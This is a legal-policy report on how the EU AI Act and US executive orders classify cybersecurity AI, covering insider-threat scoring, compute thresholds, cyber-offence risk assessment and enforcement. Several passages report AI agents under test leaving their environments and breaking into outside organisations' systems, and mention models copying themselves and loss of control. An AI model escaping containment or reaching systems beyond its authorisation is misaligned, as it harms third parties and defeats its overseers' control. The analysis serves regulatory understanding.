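Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, even though the category might seem to include software that protects a power grid from hackers. The European Commission's draft gives four examples of these cybersecurity components: an AI honeypot, a technology that engages attackers to learn their methods, a system that helps detect unauthorised access, and one that detects suspicious email addresses and stolen data.

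Suppose a water company runs two trained classifiers. One is a cybersecurity tool that checks network traffic for intruders. The other blocks any pump command that would burst a pipe, whoever sent it. The pump classifier directly protects the physical integrity of the plant, so it is a safety component even though it will also stop some hackers. A single product with both functions is not solely for cybersecurity and would be high-risk. Selling the two separately should keep the traffic classifier out of the high-risk category, since the Commission combines components only where they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. If a backup such as a mechanical valve could prevent the burst by itself, that counts against classifying the pump classifier as a safety component.

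Even the pump classifier is high-risk only if a member state has identified the water company as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. So the same product can be high-risk at one utility but not at another, and the vendor may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, because companies need not disclose this. The Commission says that vendors can comply anyway, and that critical customers can require compliance in their contracts.

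A court would probably follow the recital that excludes cybersecurity, though the exclusion has a weak legal footing because it is not in an article. Under the definition the EU adopted in July, a component can also count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A lawyer could argue that this covers an intrusion detector at a dam, since an intruder who gets past it might open the gates. But Annex III requires the provider to intend the system as a safety component, and the provider of an intrusion detector intends it to stop intruders.

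The exclusion lets utilities install new defences without waiting for a conformity assessment, which helps when attackers' tools improve within months. But security software can do damage when it fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. An AI detector that wrongly disconnected a grid operator's control servers could cause similar disruption, and under the draft it would still be outside the high-risk tier.

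### A tool that scores employees

Insider-threat tools look for employees who steal data or sabotage systems. Suppose a bank buys one that learns each employee's usual log-ins, file downloads and working hours. Every night it scores each employee from 0 to 100 and shows the security team anyone above 80. Because it learns the patterns from data, it is an AI system. A script that raises an alert after 500 downloads in a day would do part of the same job but fall outside the Act.

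Article 5 of the Act prohibits systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission treats typing rhythm as biometric data but not the content of typed text. If the bank's tool inferred anger from how employees type, it would be illegal. If it looked for angry words in their emails, the ban would probably not apply, although the Commission's example concerns the tone of an article rather than an email. Article 5 also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A vendor that advertised its score as the probability that an employee will steal would come close to breaking this ban, while a score for unusual network activity would be safer.

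If the tool is legal, the employment entry in Annex III matters because it covers systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. The Commission reads the "and" as "or", so monitoring alone is enough. It also counts potential adherence to workplace rules as behaviour and gives "employee risk profiling" as an example. Under that interpretation, the bank's tool is high-risk.

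In the next paragraph of the draft, however, the Commission excludes systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" to guard the company's property and assets, or for medical or safety purposes. A bank's data and computers are surely company assets. The two passages are compatible only if the tool's classification depends on how the score is used. The tool is then not high-risk if the score goes to the security team and serves only to protect the bank's systems, but it is high-risk if managers also see the score at appraisal time.

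The case is harder when an alert leads to an investigation and the bank dismisses the employee. Under a strict reading of "exclusively", the tool would then lose the exemption because it has affected someone's job. But companies tend to dismiss people they catch stealing, so that reading would make the exemption of almost no use to a security team. It makes more sense to exempt tools that occasionally lead to investigations, but not tools whose scores are routinely used in personnel decisions. The draft's wording doesn't settle this, and a cautious vendor would prepare for the high-risk duties.

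Article 6(3) exempts tools under the employment entry from the high-risk tier if they perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or similar work that doesn't materially influence a decision. These exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which the Commission explains as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as reliability or behaviour. A nightly risk score is clearly profiling, so its vendor cannot use the exceptions. Requiring a human to review every alert would not change the classification, because human oversight is itself a duty for high-risk systems. A program that only compiled log-in records into a monthly report, without scores or flags, could probably use an exception, but its provider would have to document the assessment and register the system in an EU database.

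A program that warns an employee before she sends a file to the wrong address is not high-risk if it alerts only her, but it loses that safe harbour if it sends the same warning to her manager. Reporting a thief to the police would not bring the bank's tool under the law enforcement entry, by analogy with the Commission's example of an accounting firm that looks for money laundering to meet its own legal obligations.

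The bank would take on a provider's duties under Article 25 if it changed the vendor's intended purpose, for example by buying the tool only for security and then using the scores for promotions. It would also have to tell the affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

### Who has to comply, and why criminals barely notice

The Act applies to providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems for the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. An American company that sells an insider-threat tool to a French bank is a provider, and the bank is a deployer.

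The definitions also cover some criminals. A gang in the EU that trains a model to choose victims and builds it into a worm is a provider, because it puts an AI system into service for its own use. It is also a deployer unless its use is personal and non-professional, which is unlikely if it makes its living from ransoms. The worm is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list theft or sabotage. In principle, the gang must still support its members' AI literacy and, if the model also writes phishing emails, mark them as machine-generated.

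The AI Act is hard to enforce against people who hide their identity, because market surveillance authorities work by asking companies for documents, ordering corrections and imposing fines. It is slightly easier to enforce against someone who openly sells a criminal chatbot to EU customers, because authorities can identify the business and its product. In both cases, police and prosecutors rely on criminal law, which applies whether or not AI is involved.

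### Exclusions

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than the type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor's tool that finds software flaws only for an intelligence agency. Under Recital 24, the Act applies if the contractor also sells the tool to a hospital or to the police, because ordinary law enforcement is not national security. The exclusion makes little difference to a bug finder, which has hardly any duties under the Act anyway. It has more effect on the insider-threat tool. An intelligence agency that scores its own officers to prevent leaks can probably rely on the exclusion, while a bank cannot.

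The Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers systems and models developed specifically for scientific research and used for nothing else, such as a university's experimental bug finder. A commercial product doesn't qualify merely because a laboratory uses it. The second covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer can therefore use an unreleased agent to attack its own simulated networks without meeting the Act's requirements.

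The Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke into an outside company's systems during a cyber evaluation, is hard to classify as either closed testing or real-world testing. The Act's definition of a real-world test assumes that somebody runs it on purpose to gather data, and nobody planned one here. But it would be odd if a developer kept the exclusion for closed testing after its agents had left the test environment. Either way, the exclusion would not cover a system already on the market.

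Free and open-source AI systems are also outside the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. This exemption covers only systems that would have had no duties beyond AI literacy, so it makes almost no difference to an open-source malware classifier. An open-source tool that scores employees for appraisals is still high-risk. Open-weight models such as tool E fall under separate rules if they are general enough to count as general-purpose models.

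### Dates

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties back by more than a year in most cases. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definition of an AI system, original prohibitions, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties |
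| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images without consent; marking duty for content generators already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

An insider-threat tool on sale in December 2026 therefore has no high-risk duties for another year, even if its vendor accepts that it is high-risk. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only in member states that have set up their authority.

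The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The Commission issued transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). It published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May and consulted on them until 23 July. Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, expects the final version by the end of the year, so the passages on employee risk profiling and company assets could still change. The final version will not be binding, like the guidelines on the definition.

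Article 111(2) also exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date from the high-risk duties, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in July that once one unit has been lawfully sold, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. Public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule suits products that stay the same, but security vendors constantly retrain their models to keep up with new behaviour. Retraining on fresh data looks like maintenance, while adding a score for managers would change the product's purpose as well as its design. For updates between those two, vendors will have to judge for themselves whether the exemption still applies.

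## When does EU law single out a model for its cyber abilities?

The AI Act has no category for models that can hack. Chapter V of the Act selects models by how general they are and how much computation went into training them. Only providers of selected models must find out how much their models could help an attacker. These rules apply to models separately from the rules for AI systems, so they cover the company that trained the model inside a hacking agent even if another company built the agent. The European Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for systems.

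### What counts as a general-purpose model

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text (including computer code), speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22, but raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not consider such models typical of those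 the Act should cover.

Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. For some large language models built on a design called the dense transformer, the Commission approximates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The amount of data therefore matters as much as the size of the model. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model reportedly behind WormGPT, was trained on only about 400 billion tokens, which gives 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so it is probably not a general-purpose model under the rule.

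Providers of general-purpose models must document their models for the AI Office and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties concerns hacking. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The licence may still contain proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public security. A developer could therefore keep the exemption while forbidding the use of its model to attack other people's computers.

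### A narrow bug-finding model

A large model is not general-purpose if it can do only a few things. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. By the same reasoning, Chapter V would not cover a model trained from scratch on source code if it can only mark lines likely to contain a memory error. Only general-purpose models can be classed as having systemic risk, so the Commission could not apply the stricter rules to this bug finder even if it found flaws that every frontier model missed.

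It is unclear how narrow a model has to be to fall under the exception. A maker could describe a model that finds flaws, writes exploits for them and drafts repairs as performing either one task or three. A general language model tuned to find bugs would be harder to exclude, because tuning leaves most of its other skills in place. The models with the strongest results in AISI's tests are general, so the exception matters less now than it would if a laboratory built an equally capable specialized model.

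The other older tools are also outside Chapter V. An attack kit and a worm contain no trained model, and a malware classifier sorts files without generating language.

### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

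Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of their peak. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the utilisation and the time in seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

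The result is about three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and less than a third of the 10^26 threshold in some US laws. The model would pass the EU threshold on the 29th day of training and would need about 290 days on the same chips to reach 10^26. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which gives a range of 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^25 here, still between the two thresholds.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run starts, which in this example would make the notification due before the model existed.

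The result also depends on which computation the developer must count. A developer that lets a model attempt a hacking exercise 100 times and trains on the ten best attempts must count the computation for all 100, unless the attempts are publicly accessible. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose answers it uses to teach a smaller one, a method called distillation. A small model could therefore learn much of its hacking skill from a frontier model and stay far below the 10^25 threshold.

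| Figure | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines | Probably a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 FLOP | Article 51 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| One third of the original model's training compute | Commission guidelines | A firm that modifies the model probably becomes a provider |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Annex XIII | Presumption of a high impact on the EU market, one factor in designation |

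These figures do not appear to have changed in 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Digital Omnibus brings later deadlines, new bans, wider permission to process personal data for detecting bias and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, and its summary does not mention the compute thresholds. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and can revise its own guidelines at any time.

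### Designation and rebuttal

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, 60 independent experts whose fields, according to the European Commission, include the risks of cyber offence. The Commission must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, reach in the EU market and the number of registered end-users. The evaluation criterion includes the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

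The EU AI Act's criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk do not mention hacking, though a cyber benchmark would count as an evaluation, which the criteria do include. If a small open model matched the frontier at breaking into networks but was mediocre at everything else, the Commission could argue that its impact was equivalent to that of a frontier model, since the Act allows it to consider impact as well as capabilities. The provider would reply that the Act compares models by their overall abilities, because it regulates them for being general. The text supports either reading. If the Commission designates the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

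A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks even if its provider has reduced those risks. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable therefore cannot take the underlying model it shares with Mythos out of the systemic-risk category.

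EU law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a much harder simulated network than the one Claude Mythos Preview finished in April. A company that trained a model as capable as Mythos Preview in 2027 could therefore argue that the model was no longer among the most advanced, although a poorly defended hospital would be in as much danger from it as before. The Commission could reject the argument, and it would also take the amount of training compute into account.

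### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

Recital 110 of the Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among the possible systemic risks, including help with discovering flaws, exploiting them and using exploits in an operation. It also mentions models that use tools to interfere with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The article sets no score at which hacking ability becomes unacceptable.

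The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means the risk of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can add to this risk by making such attacks much easier for unskilled people or by increasing the damage that skilled attackers can do.

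Signatories start with existing evidence, such as research and past incidents. They then test the model with the tools and effort a realistic attacker would have, which partly answers Booz Allen's objection that tests of a bare model understate the risk. They also work out how the model could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. In most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. Finally, they compare the results with risk tiers they defined in advance and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They report all of this to the AI Office before the model goes on sale.

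Each company sets its own threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's "Critical" tier is one such threshold, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the model reached it. The Code allows such a release if the company can justify its judgement that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Letting companies set the threshold allows tests that fit a particular model, and companies can update them faster than a legislature could. But it also lets a company under commercial pressure decide how much risk is too much, and the AI Office has to find the weaknesses in its reasoning.

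A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. PPC Land reported in 2025 that Meta would not sign. The European Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, from the summer of 2026, the Commission again listed cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

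### Firms that tune someone else's model

Most security companies tune an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it counts a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

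For example, suppose a security firm takes an open dense transformer model with eight billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's approximation, the original training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold for a general-purpose model and far below the one for systemic risk. The firm would become a provider if its tuning used more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the equivalent of training on five trillion tokens. Tuning the model on five billion tokens of vulnerability reports takes 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of that amount. A firm that tunes a small model like tool E therefore takes on no Chapter V duties, even if the tuning makes the model much better at hacking.

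If the firm doesn't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. A firm that exceeds that amount when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the rule applies only to downstream firms. If the original provider tunes its own model for security work, it is still the same model, and the provider's existing duties cover the new version.

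The rule spares small businesses. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not face all the obligations, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification increases risk. For example, undoing an open frontier model's training to refuse harmful requests can take very little compute, far less than a third of the original amount, yet make the model considerably more dangerous. The Commission could still classify the person who did this as a provider, because its underlying test is a significant change in systemic risk and the fraction is only indicative, but this would achieve little if that person uploaded the model anonymously.

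### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An implementing regulation sets out the procedures for evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

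The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports on October speeches by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. She said the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether the models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

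That question had become urgent because, in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security practices in response.

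The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so neither company yet faces a formal finding.

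The AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it, because they estimate their own compute, run most of the tests and set their own risk tiers. Uuk describes an open letter, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, that asks EU leaders to build the capacity to check these claims. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that the office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety.

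### Does the research exclusion cover escaped test agents?

Lawyers argued in October that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing. The Act's wording supports this argument. Its general exclusion for testing before a product reaches the market applies to models as well as systems, and its definition of a general-purpose model has a separate exception for research and development. Read literally, the Act does not count an unreleased model as a general-purpose model, so the developer has no duty under Chapter V to assess the model's risks.

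The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise. They count a model's life from the start of its main training run and require providers to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that life. The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. This duty would be strange if the rest of the chapter did not yet apply to the model. Stanciuc's article cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

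The outcome may depend on which models the agents were running. The Commission regards every later version that a provider develops from one main training run as the same model. If an agent used a model that was already on sale, or a newer version of it, the companies would find it hard to invoke the exception for work before release. Their position is strongest for a model they never released. Even then, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others.

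If a company released the model after the incident, the Commission could ask whether the model's risk assessment took proper account of an agent that had already broken into someone else's systems. This argument is simpler than a case about the test itself because it concerns a product on the market, so the Commission would not first have to persuade a court that the Act governs experiments.

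## What counts as AI under US orders and laws, and which models are singled out?

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. Congress has defined artificial intelligence in two laws, one about research and one about the armed forces, and neither definition puts duties on a company just because it makes or sells security tools. Rules for developers come mostly from presidential orders and from California and New York. They apply to a few models, which officials pick by training compute or, since June 2026, by a classified test of hacking ability.

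### The two federal definitions

Presidents usually cite the definition of AI in section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the US Code. According to govinfo, the government's publishing site, Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021 as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organises federal AI research. Its opening sentence, which follows the OECD's 2019 text, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have defined. Congress added that such systems use input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use "model inference" to work out options for information or action.

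Lawyers and journalists often leave out that added sentence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, gives only the opening sentence, as does the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). But the added sentence affects whether the scripted attack kit counts as AI. Some kits choose a module by themselves, which is a very simple decision, so a lawyer could argue that the kit is AI under the opening sentence alone. But the kit doesn't build a model of its target or draw inferences from one, so it falls outside the definition if the added sentence is a condition. A vendor's opponent could reply that Congress meant the sentence only as a description. Courts generally try to give every sentence of a statute some effect, though, so the kit is probably not AI.

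The trained classifier meets both sentences of the definition. It predicts whether a file is malicious, people chose that objective, and blocking the file changes a virtual environment. The model it applies came from automated analysis of labelled files.

In practice, a language model meets the older definition, because it predicts the next piece of text and whoever turns it into an agent gives it a goal. The wording could leave room for doubt, because it still requires "human-defined" objectives and does not list content among the outputs. The OECD changed both points in 2023.

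The other definition is in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which told the Pentagon how to organise its work on AI. It is a list, and Congress introduced it with "includes", so the list may not be complete. A system or technique qualifies if it fits any one of five descriptions:

- It performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or it can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data.
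- It solves tasks that require human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
- It is designed to think or act like a human, as with neural networks.
- It is a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
- It is designed to act rationally, as with a software agent that reaches goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

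A malware classifier qualifies as machine learning even if its maker has stopped training it. The attack kit probably does not qualify, since a person does the planning by choosing the target, the module and what happens afterwards.

Read literally, section 238(g) makes the 2003 worm an AI system, although the EU test excludes it. The worm runs without oversight on networks its author has never seen, and it need not learn anything because the definition lists learning as an alternative, after the word "or". One could argue that a program performs tasks "under" unpredictable circumstances only if it adjusts to them, and that a worm just fails when its exploit doesn't work. That limit is sensible, but Congress did not include it in the definition.

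### How the budget office reads the 2019 definition

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how federal agencies operate, issued memorandum M-25-21 on agencies' own use of AI. The memo implements a January 2025 executive order but defines AI differently. The order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, relies on the Title 15 definition, while OMB used section 238(g) because the statutes that govern agencies' use of AI refer to it.

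OMB then told agencies how to read the list, and two of its instructions matter for security tools. Agencies must not exclude a system for being too simple, whatever its type of model, number of parameters or amount of training data. The definition does exclude systems whose behaviour comes only from rules that people defined, and systems that merely repeat a practice they have observed. OMB's example is robotic process automation, which copies an office worker's clicks and keystrokes.

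If the spam filter with three weights learned them from old emails, it might fall outside the EU definition, because the Commission's guidelines treat some regression methods as too basic. The same filter counts as AI under M-25-21, in which OMB ruled out the argument that it is too simple. If an analyst typed in the weights, the filter does not count under M-25-21. OMB's distinction between learned and hand-written software is easier to apply than the Commission's test, though it also depends on the development records.

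Whether the symbolic solver counts as AI also depends on the definition. It looks like AI under the Title 15 definition, because it turns a program into a set of conditions and reasons from them to an input. It probably also qualifies under the AI Act as a logic-based approach. But people wrote every rule the solver follows, and OMB's list of the techniques that section 238(g) covers names only kinds of learning and generative AI. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still count the solver, though little in the memo supports doing so.

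| Tool | Title 15 | Section 238(g), read literally | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scripted attack kit | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| B. Worm | Probably not | Yes | No |
| C. Bug finder | Solver: probably. Simple fuzzer: probably not | Solver: probably. Simple fuzzer: arguable | No, unless part of it learned from data |
| D. Trained classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E. Small open-weight language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
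| F. Frontier model as an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agency that uses a classifier must list it in its inventory of AI uses and decide whether the use is "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A mail filter would rarely qualify, but a program that scores federal staff as possible leakers might if the agency suspended people based on the score. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it and keep people in control. The OMB memo excludes national security systems, so it does not cover the Pentagon's most sensitive networks.

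M-25-21 binds agencies, not their suppliers, though a vendor with government customers will have to provide the information they need. It applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI. If a bug finder combined a solver with a small learned component that ranks files, only the learned component would be covered. Poretschkin suggests a stricter approach for the EU, which would classify the whole system by its most advanced component.

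### The dual-use foundation model, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's order of October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), was the first US measure to single out models by what they could do to computers. It also used the Title 15 definition of AI, and it defined an "AI model" separately as a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. On top of these definitions it placed a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". A model belonged to it only if it met all of these conditions:

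- Its developer had trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well, or somebody could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety.

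The order gave three examples of such tasks. One was enabling powerful offensive cyber operations against a wide range of possible targets through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. The other two concerned weapons of mass destruction and escape from human control. Safeguards did not take a model out of the category. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model with different restrictions, would both have qualified.

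The condition on parameters would have excluded tool E, because a model with eight billion parameters falls short of "tens of billions", no matter how good a security firm makes it at finding flaws.

Nobody had a settled test for hacking ability in 2023, so the Biden administration used training compute as an interim criterion. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The reports covered training plans, protection of the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory reach 10^20 operations a second. That would take 100,000 chips running at 10^15 operations a second each, ten times as many as in the earlier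 example's cluster.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the one he revoked. Both orders have the government check powerful models for cyber danger. Biden's order used a federal law on defence production to make reporting compulsory and published its criteria, whereas Trump's is voluntary and its criteria are secret.

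### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no definition of AI or of an AI model. The only term it defines for this purpose is "covered frontier model", and it defines that by reference to a test which other officials had to design. The order sets up the following sequence:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities.
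2. The NSA's director determines the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer that wishes to can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
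5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The wording of the second step is ambiguous. The NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could mean only setting the threshold, or also deciding on each model. The difference may not matter much, since whoever sets the threshold on a secret test largely decides which models pass it.

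The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected security firms on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January, two months before the public release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3, which covers frontier models, authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models. The government keeps all its other legal powers, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic. The order also contains the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue under section 3(c).

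Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) places the order after a series of deregulatory measures and describes it as a pivot towards evaluating advanced models before their release. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system for AI models, citing the letter to Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These are only two cases, and OpenAI agreed to its restriction, but a company that has watched a competitor withdraw its best models will probably feel pressure to accept an invitation from the same government.

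Missing definitions matter less here than in the EU because the threshold determines which tools are covered. The attack kit and the worm contain no model, so nobody would submit them for testing. The malware classifier is a model but doesn't carry out attacks, which leaves the frontier agent's model as the obvious candidate. If any model has passed the threshold, GPT-6.2 Astra probably has, given its results on AISI's hardest network, but the government has published no list.

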